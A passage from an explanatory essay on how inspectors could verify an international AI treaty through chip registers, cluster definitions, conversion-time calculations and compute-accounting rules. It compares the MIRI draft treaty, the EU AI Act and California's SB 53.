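The US Congress is considering requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters fit advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism", a term that covers both timed signals and on-site audits. In early December 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that legislators might attach to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia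 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing, so Foster's account is the only evidence that it said this, though the demonstrations on H100s make the account believable.

Even if it passes, the act would be a modest start for treaty inspectors. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an operator who knew the date could move chips beforehand. The requirement also applies only to chips that go abroad or change hands there, so Washington would learn a good deal about chips in countries such as Malaysia,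 but the act would not give Beijing any information about chips in the United States.

### Old stock, gaming cards and faster chips

Chips made before a treaty are the hardest to register, because no inspector watched them leave the factory. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them through sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, satellite images and whistleblowers. They expect intelligence services to find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure whether they would find sites with 1,000.

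AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so if inspectors tracked all new production, the hidden stock would gradually wear out. Before then, it could still be used for a prohibited training run. The draft prohibits runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 1,000 hidden H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach that total in about 29 days.

Gaming cards pose a different problem because the hardware that draws video-game graphics can also train AI models. A threshold low enough to include them would require inspectors to keep track of home computers, but a higher one would leave out cards that a determined buyer could link together in large numbers. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside the registered groups. Scher and colleagues expect few powerful chips to remain unregistered once the larger groups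 are on the register. That is plausible for H100s, which cost around $30,000 each in 2025, but less so for gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone.

Manufacturers have also legally designed chips to fit just under the limits. The first American rule, in 2022, tested both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese buyers versions with slower links. The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test, as the National Law Review records, and judged chips by processing performance. Nvidia's best gaming card was then slightly over the limit of 4,800, so the company released a slower model for China. A treaty that counted the total capacity of all the chips at a site would remove most of the advantage of such designs, because four chips just below 4,800 would count for more than one H100.

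Rising chip performance calls for the same remedy. If a treaty capped a site at 10,000 chips, an operator could replace each one with a model two and a half times as fast and have the capacity of 25,000 old chips without exceeding the cap. A register kept in H100-equivalents would show the increase. But if the register used a fixed performance threshold for individual chips, ordinary consumer products would eventually cross it and add hardware that nobody needs to inspect.

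The MIRI draft goes much further by restricting research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, and it allows for limits on yearly production. Few governments or chip companies would accept such terms today, and a treaty without them would need regular changes to its definitions. The draft makes such changes easier than nuclear law does. Under nuclear law, an addition to the list of materials binds a state only after that state accepts it. Under the draft, the technical body can propose new technical definitions for every member at once, but the United States and China can each veto them.

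## Could the object be the compute cluster?

Ten thousand AI chips can train a frontier model if fast cables join them, but mostly cannot if they are scattered across ten thousand offices. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss this difference. A right to inspect compute clusters would cover the connections as well as the chips, so inspectors could tell the two cases apart.

A cluster resembles a nuclear facility more than nuclear material. It stays in one place, needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and has doors that inspectors can monitor with cameras. But IAEA inspectors enter a fuel factory because of the uranium inside, and the uranium remains under safeguards when it leaves. If the cluster is the object of inspection, inspectors can no longer inspect a chip once it leaves, unless it joins another cluster or the treaty tracks chips separately.

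Unlike a nuclear plant, a cluster may be spread across several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts even widely separated chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them.

### The "covered chip cluster"

The object in the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the *covered chip cluster*, which is any group of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if fast links join them, or if a network lets them share a job. Only the first example in this table comes from the draft.

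| Clause | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity above 16 H100-equivalents | To catch groups fast enough for a large training run | Three servers in one building, with eight H100s each |
| Chip memory above 1,280 gigabytes | To catch slower groups that could still hold a large model | Nine chips as fast as an H100 but with twice its memory |
| In the same place | To catch chips that nobody has connected yet | 3,000 boxed chips in a storeroom |
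| Links between servers above 25 gigabits a second in total | To catch neighbouring sites that work as one | Two halls joined by fibre under a street |
| Networked to work together | To catch distant sites on slower links | Twenty small sites training one model |

The capacity limit is lower than the word "cluster" suggests. Two eight-chip servers have exactly 16 H100s and fall outside the definition, but adding a third server brings all three within it. The draft's other examples include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (a single cabinet with 72 chips), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

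Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to hinder secret training across many sites. In the simplest version, each site holds a full copy of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model with roughly 80 billion parameters. Without the limit, a cheater could equip many small sites with slow chips that had a lot of memory.

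The co-location clause would let inspectors into a storeroom full of unconnected chips, which a narrower definition of a cluster would exclude. But the draft does not specify how close together chips must be to count as co-located. Its example of three servers in one building suggests that the building is the unit, but it is unclear whether two unconnected buildings on the same campus would count as one cluster.

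An empty data centre also falls outside the definition, even if its power supply and cooling are ready for 50,000 chips. An AI treaty could close this gap the way the IAEA closed a similar one after Iraq, by requiring design information as soon as anyone decides to build.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the 16-chip threshold might eventually need to drop to eight. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

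### How quickly could a cluster break the limit?

For nuclear material, conversion time tells the IAEA how often to visit. The equivalent for a cluster is the time it would need to reach a treaty's limit on training:

time = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved)

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Each H100 would then perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and sixteen would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days (10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>)). The draft requires approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and prohibits those above 10<sup>24</sup>.

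| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

These figures are deliberately pessimistic, like the IAEA's conversion times. They assume the whole cluster works on one job, the software is ready and nothing breaks. But even at the slower speed used for the 29-day estimate for 1,000 hidden chips, occasional visits to large clusters would come too late.

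Under the draft's assumptions, inspectors who visited monthly would arrive before a prohibited run could finish only if the cluster had no more than about 390 H100s. With yearly visits, the limit would be 32. If inspectors left a 10,000-chip site at noon on Monday, the operator could finish a prohibited run by Tuesday afternoon.

A late visit is also less useful than it would be at a nuclear plant. If a state removes plutonium, the plutonium is still missing when inspectors return. After a prohibited training run, the chips are still in the same racks with the same cables, so inspectors could discover the run only from records made during it, such as power readings or network logs.

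The draft therefore requires continuous on-site verification of how covered clusters use their chips. The technical body could choose among resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared jobs. If it judged these methods insufficient, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Belfield describes a lighter check. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, without learning what the chips are computing, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job.

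#### Could slower cables make periodic visits enough?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in each group would have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything outside. A slow link can carry the text that goes into and out of a finished model, but training across groups requires much more traffic.

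At the draft's speeds, 128 isolated H100s would need 91 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Inspectors who came every month could check the cables and seals before any group of chips could finish. This would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. But it would make the site useless for large permitted training runs, and it would protect less well if developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

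The limit on training also affects how often inspectors must come. If a treaty allowed runs of up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, all the times in the last column would be a hundred times longer, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 12 days. Baker and colleagues concentrate on organisations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and suggest that a practical threshold could be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, which might fall below such a threshold, would take less than two and a half days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but almost eight months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Negotiators would therefore have to set the minimum size of a covered cluster and the limit on training together.

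### What could inspectors examine in the building?

IAEA inspectors compare a plant's declared design with the plant itself, sometimes starting during construction, when they can still see behind the walls. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting this *design information verification* to check data centres for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared clusters. They class it as a supplement to stronger methods, because checking a known building cannot reveal a cluster somewhere else.

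A treaty could give inspectors a site's floor plans, electrical and cooling diagrams, cabling map and list of entrances. They could walk through the building and look for anything that did not match these documents. Suppose an operator declares 8,000 H100s. At 6 megawatts for every 5,000 chips, the site should need 9.6 megawatts. If its transformers and cooling equipment can handle 15 megawatts, the unexplained 5.4 megawatts could supply another 4,500 chips. The operator may have built for future expansion, but inspectors would have a reason to ask where the extra cables go.

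Cabling also shows which chips can work together. A thick bundle of fibre from a declared hall to an undeclared building next door suggests that the two form one cluster. Inspectors could work out the capacity of the link from the equipment at each end. Cameras at the entrances and loading bays could record chips coming and going. Data centres already use security cameras, so these would intrude less than most other equipment inspectors might bring.

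Power sensors would reveal more. In the example of the oversized training job, they would show that the server hall had run at full load for three weeks, but not whether it had run one prohibited job or hundreds of small permitted ones. Baker and colleagues think such measurements may distinguish training a model from running one, but are too coarse to enforce a rule against a particular kind of training.

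*Network taps*, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, could help settle the question. But the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware right beside the chips, and any tap might expose a company's secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the design of each device, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit how much data can leave the site.

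A right to inspect "the cluster" would leave it unclear whether inspectors could install such a tap. The operator could argue that the cables belong to the cluster but the data passing through them belongs to its customers. It could say the same of job schedules, training code, training data, model weights and customers' names. If negotiators want inspectors to see any of these, the treaty has to name them. Otherwise, inspectors could show that a building contains the declared machine and that it has been running, but not what it has been used for.

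### How small a cluster can stay hidden?

All of this applies to buildings that inspectors know about, but the largest undeclared ones would be hard to miss. A single H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. But a government could disguise such a site as another energy-intensive business, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none is a data centre.

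Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This agrees with Scher and colleagues, who expect satellites to help somewhat at 1,000 H100-equivalents and not at all at 100. To find sites below 10 megawatts, states would depend on sales records, informers, and surveillance of the black market. Even a site above 10 megawatts might not stand out, because about 500 data centres worldwide were already larger than that in 2023.

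Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which located the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. The survey of buildings looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies should do much better. But one per cent of the 3.4 million chips with small or unidentified owners would be enough for three secret clusters of 10,000 chips each.

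The draft's timetable for finding all these clusters is hard to believe, so either the deadline or the definition of a cluster would have to change. The draft gives each country 120 days to locate every cluster above the 16-chip line and move it into a declared facility. But in an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to need 100 days to register clusters of more than 100 H100-equivalents and two years to register the rest.

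A secret cluster also becomes easier to hide over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. If that continued, a model that needed 10,000 chips at the start of a treaty would need about 1,100 after two years and 370 after three, far too few for satellites to find. Chips also perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year, so a cluster of a given capacity needs less power and gives off less heat.

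Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the cluster needed for a violation got smaller, the first part of enforcement to fail would be finding hidden clusters. They see one way to contain the problem, which is to track every new chip from the factory so that inspectors would only have to search for chips that already existed when the treaty began. A treaty based on clusters would therefore need a chip register.

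Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) find in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that someone hiding a cluster is less likely to choose the seabed than an underground or disguised site on land, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

### Splitting one job among many sites

A government that could not hide 100,000 chips in one place might hide 5,000 in each of 20 places, since each site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that even if splitting up the chips made a training run 30 per cent more expensive, a state determined to cheat could afford it.

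Splitting a job between sites is difficult because they have to keep their copies of the model in agreement. In ordinary training, they exchange adjustments after every batch of data. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. Sending that takes 64 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, which is far too long if a batch takes only a few seconds to process. But if the sites work independently and exchange results once an hour, a connection of one gigabit a second is enough, because it carries the data in about 27 minutes.

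The draft's threshold of 25 gigabits a second would miss such a connection. The clause on chips "networked to perform workloads together" is meant to cover it, but is much harder to apply. Inspectors can measure a cable's capacity, but they would need traffic records from two distant buildings to show that the buildings share a job.

Companies have already trained large models across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips in more than one data centre, although its own high-capacity network connected the data centres. Experiments with much slower links were still small in 2024, when *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* appeared. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described the growing success of decentralised training as a challenge for inspections. A secret run across a few medium-sized sites is therefore plausible. A run across hundreds of tiny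 sites is less plausible, because every additional site adds equipment to maintain and people who might talk.

Splitting a cluster across sites could get around even the 16-chip line. About 390 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month if splitting didn't slow them down, and 25 sites with 16 chips each could hold them. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $12 million. The draft forbids governments to split clusters, rotate chips between sites or link small groups for a prohibited run, and it restricts research into training methods that would make this easier. The 25 sites would therefore be illegal as a group, but an inspector who visited one of them would find nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and checks on the custody of chips to work better than site inspections here, because neither depends on the size of any one site.

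### Shared buildings and military sites

Many data centres house several companies' equipment. Suppose ten tenants each keep 12 H100s in a locked cage in the same building. Under the draft, the 120 chips count as one covered cluster because they are in the same place. Under Baker and colleagues' definition, they are ten separate clusters, each far too small to matter, because no single organisation controls all the chips. The draft's approach guards better against a cheat who splits a cluster among several company names, but it would subject tenants to inspection because of their neighbours' chips.

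The draft would also make shared buildings more common, because it would generally move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger monitored buildings, while their owners kept the chips and used them remotely. Inspectors could borrow a method from nuclear inspection and treat each cage as its own accounting area, with its own power meter and its own record of the cables that enter it.

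Customers who rent chips are harder to track. A company could rent 2,000 chips from each of five cloud providers and use them all for one job. Each provider would see an ordinary customer, and inspectors with no right to see customers' names could not connect the five contracts. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and their governments to report violations, because they can usually detect violations sooner than an international inspector could. If they failed to report a violation they should have noticed, that would suggest they were involved.

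Military data centres are the hardest case. Many exceed the 16-chip line for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues concede that countries may see the draft's lighter checks at such sites as unfair. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments not to put AI data centres on sensitive military sites.

If one country suspects that another has an undeclared cluster on a base, it can request a *challenge inspection*. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the draft treaty's executive council must first approve each one by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own bases. Under the Chemical Weapons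 Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the Convention's own executive council vote to stop it.

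## Could the object be the training run?

Unlike chips and clusters, a training run may be over by the time inspectors arrive. Inspectors can learn about a run only from the developer's advance declaration, by watching it happen, or by reconstructing it later from records.

Governments have put numerical limits on events before. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Each country could estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves. A training run sends out no such signal, so a limit on its size depends far more on declarations and on access to the data centre. The advantage of choosing the run is that most proposed treaties aim to limit training itself, and chips and clusters are only the means of training.

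### Estimating the size of a run

For many language models, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A *token* is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

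Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Inspectors can check this figure against the hardware. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so the run should take them 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. The figure comes from the developer's code and data, while the check uses the operator's chips and job schedule. If the schedule shows that the chips were busy for 70 days, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 35.

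The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. They recommend the short formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Other models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. If such a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An inspector who put the full 600 billion into the formula would get a figure 15 times too high.

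### What each threshold triggers

The thresholds in existing laws and in the MIRI draft treaty differ by a factor of up to 10,000, and crossing them has very different consequences.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitored runs | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Inspectors see the code and data, and must approve the run |
| MIRI draft, further training of a finished model | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban |
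| MIRI draft, any run | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notice to the Commission, safety tests, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU guidance on modified models | One-third of the original model's compute | The company that modified the model takes on a developer's duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Published safety information, incident reports |

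The run in the example would require a notice in Brussels and nothing in California, and it would be 12 times the limit in the draft treaty's ban.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and must give its estimate and the method behind it. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that the developer's own safeguards make it harmless.

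The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects this threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, still records it as in force in September. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers apply to companies that do business in Europe, and do not give anyone the right to be present in a foreign data centre during a training run.

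California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a federal executive order that the White House has since revoked. The law requires developers to publish and report information, but it does not provide for inspectors either.

Of these rules, only the MIRI draft would send inspectors to a training run. It would separately limit further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and many were free to download. A treaty could not stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it could stop large modifications.

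### What counts towards the total?

Two lawyers could agree on a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and still disagree about whether a particular run had crossed it, because the total depends on the rules about which operations to count.

*Number format* is the simplest case. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones to save time. If a law counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, the example run would fall to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the EU threshold. The Commission therefore counts every operation equally. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the actual operation count and its 16-bit equivalent, so an 8-bit run still counts in full and a 32-bit run would probably count double. SB 53 also covers whole-number operations, which are not strictly floating-point operations.

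*Reinforcement learning* is harder to count, because much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks rather than into changing its parameters. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters produces 1 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best 100 billion:

- training on the selected attempts: 6 × 100 billion × 100 billion = 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP
- producing all the attempts: 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

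If only the compute for training counts, the draft treaty allows this run, subject to approval. If the compute for the attempts counts too, the total is 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, well over the limit for further training. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but leaves unclear whether the attempts count. For models near the EU threshold, the Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

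The EU has a similar rule for *synthetic data*, which is text that an AI model writes for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count the compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data is hard to distinguish from the rest of the internet. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data, though this would help its competitors.

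The EU also lets developers leave out the compute for safety tests and for training the separate models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. In *distillation*, where one model learns from another's outputs, developers don't have to count the compute used to train the original model.

Failed experiments do not count in the EU either, if people learn from them but discard the results. That is reasonable for a law about finished products, but in a treaty it would make cheating easier, because an operator could describe a successful run as a failure and keep the weights. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by applying its limits to any training run, whatever the outcome.

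The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in estimates of training compute, so a developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

#### Many small runs

A developer can also split a model's training into several runs. The MIRI draft's limits apply to each run, and runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no report. Twelve runs of 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, each continuing from the last, would together exceed the 10<sup>23</sup> limit for further training. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner may keep unregistered, could finish them in about 79 days at the draft's assumed speed. Nothing in the draft's definition of a run or in Article IV, which sets the limits, requires adding the twelve together.

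EU law handles this better when one company does all the work. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model, so the compute adds up. SB 53 also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The EU rule is weaker when a second company modifies the model. That company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It could add up to 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model without taking on those duties, which is 40 times what the MIRI draft would allow for further training. If three companies in turn each added slightly less than that, the model would have received almost twice its original training compute in total, with each company below the threshold. The guidelines apply the threshold to a single modification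 and don't address a series of them. The Commission says that few modifications were large enough to trigger the duties in 2025 and that it may change its approach.

A treaty could solve the problem by limiting the cumulative compute behind each model. Inspectors would then need to know which earlier model each run started from, so the records of one run would no longer be enough.

### What inspectors could examine under Article IV

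Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a government must report every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China then go to the data centre to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Each country's inspectors must approve the run in writing before it begins, and either side can refuse or demand changes.

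The treaty's technical body may monitor the run and ask for the finished model and *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Because developers often adjust a run in progress, the technical body approves some small changes in advance, and the government reports them as they happen.

An inspector under Article IV could stop a training run by withholding a signature. The United States and China would in effect have a veto over each other's medium-sized training runs, and over everyone else's. IAEA inspectors have no comparable power, and must not delay even a shipment of uranium.

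The access has limits. Officials see the data under supervision, a log records what they open, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. Even so, the officials would be reading a rival country's training methods, and few governments would allow that today.

Full access also gives less assurance than it seems to. A run well below the ban's threshold could still use 10 trillion tokens of data. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need about 250,000 years to read it all, so inspectors would have to rely on samples and on software that searches for suspicious material. They would also have to confirm that the code and data they had seen were the ones the chips used.

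The mandate begins before the first operation and more or less ends with the final checkpoint. Article IV does not restrict what the owner does with the finished model, unless that involves more training.

### Checking a run without reading everything

Several proposals would let inspectors check a declaration while seeing much less. Most of them build on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which sets out a scheme in four steps:

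1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights changed but does not reveal them.
2. The developer keeps a record of each run, including the code, the order of the data and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run produced each one.
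4. To test the developer's records, they repeat parts of the run and compare the results.

The scheme also relies on a register of chips, because an unregistered chip would never be in the sample.

Random sampling lets inspectors do the third step with little work, as it does in a search for missing chips. If a secret run used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at a site, a random sample of 50 chips' logs would almost certainly include at least one from a chip used in the run. But sampling works only if the operator cannot alter the logs.

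Sampling helps with the fourth step too. Suppose the checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 segments, and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors repeat 30 segments chosen at random, they have a 96 per cent chance of repeating at least one false segment. Repeating 30 segments of the example run would take 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about ten days on 1,000 H100s.

Those H100s would have to be in a data centre that both sides trusted, because the developer would be handing over real code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". An honest repeat also may not match the original exactly, because chips round off their results and small differences in the order of the calculations change the rounding. Inspectors must therefore allow some tolerance, and a developer could try to hide cheating within it. Baker and colleagues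 list detecting code and data designed to fool such repeat runs as an unsolved problem.

#### Accounting for computing time

Repeating part of a declared run cannot show that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors could keep accounts of computing time, as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. The operator would declare what every chip did, and inspectors would verify as many of the jobs as they could. The operator would then have to show that the unverified time was too short for a violation.

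The lower the treaty's limit, the more exact the accounts have to be. Ten thousand H100s, as calculated earlier, can perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, inspectors can leave almost a third of that computing unexplained and still rule out a violation at the site. If it is 10<sup>24</sup>, they can leave only about 3 per cent unexplained. At a site with 100,000 chips under the same limit, the figure falls to 0.3 per cent, and failed jobs, repairs and tests could easily use up more than that.

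An operator might also exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. If a job ran at 45 per cent of peak speed but the operator reported 30 per cent, a third of the declared time would be free for other work. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how fast the job should have run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

Limiting the network connections between groups of chips would make large runs impractical and so reduce the need for such exact accounts. Another option is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report to inspectors only whether they matched. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years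 and then fit it to existing chips.

#### How ready are these methods?

Engineers have built parts of these systems, but no government could yet rely on them against another government. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that, until research made substantial progress, operators could probably get around methods that rely on chips or monitoring devices. They considered whistleblower programmes and interviews much closer to ready because these need no new technology.

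The closest evidence from 2026 concerns methods for monitoring models in use. Ansari rated 20 of them and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial service. That finding assumes the company cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself and wanted to cheat.

If a treaty took effect soon, inspectors would therefore have to be on site, with access to records and staff. Article IV's requirement for all the code and data partly substitutes for technology that does not exist yet.

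### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Even if inspectors could measure every run exactly, a FLOP limit would be useful only if larger runs tended to produce more dangerous models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of this assumption, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, more compute does not always mean more risk, and thresholds ignore how people use a model after training.

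Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute thresholds in the same year, but only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Compute is practical for this because a developer can estimate it, and a regulator can check it, before the model exists. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

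These positions are closer than they sound, because Hooker's objections count most heavily against using FLOP to measure danger, while Heim and Koessler use it to decide which models to examine. False alarms are tolerable in a filter, and the EU's rules allow for them. For example, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model in the Commission's view, even if it took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, ten times the amount that normally marks one. Missing a dangerous model is much more serious, and since 2024 it has become clearer how that could happen.

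#### Better algorithms

The EU published its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in July 2024. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend has held since then, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to match the abilities of a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in July 2024.

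Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the *transformer* design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would bring about two years of normal progress at once, and inspectors might have little warning. The MIRI draft therefore restricts both large runs and research into better training methods, though the research is much harder to verify.

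Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU's rule is meant to catch models as capable as the most advanced of the day. As those models grow, the Commission could reasonably raise the threshold, and the AI Act lets it do so without new legislation. A treaty meant to prevent a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering its threshold. Each reduction would bring more companies under inspection and require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

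#### Training after the main run

Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to improve a model after its main training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested how predictable the gains are. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers software could check. In a series of longer runs, they fitted a curve to the first 8,000 hours of chip time and used it to forecast results up to 16,000 hours. They say the method they developed through these experiments scales predictably.

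This partly supports compute thresholds, which depend on a steady relationship between compute and results. But the amounts of compute are small. If the chips performed like H100s at 40 per cent of their peak, 16,000 hours would come to about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would need approval under the MIRI draft. Under the EU's one-third rule, it would matter only if the original training had taken less than about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is too little for the model to count as general-purpose. The experiments also covered a fairly small model and a narrow kind of task, so they do not show how much danger this much extra training could add to a large model.

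#### More computing at run time

A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem or by having it try many times and keeping the best answer. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so neither is a training run under any of the definitions above.

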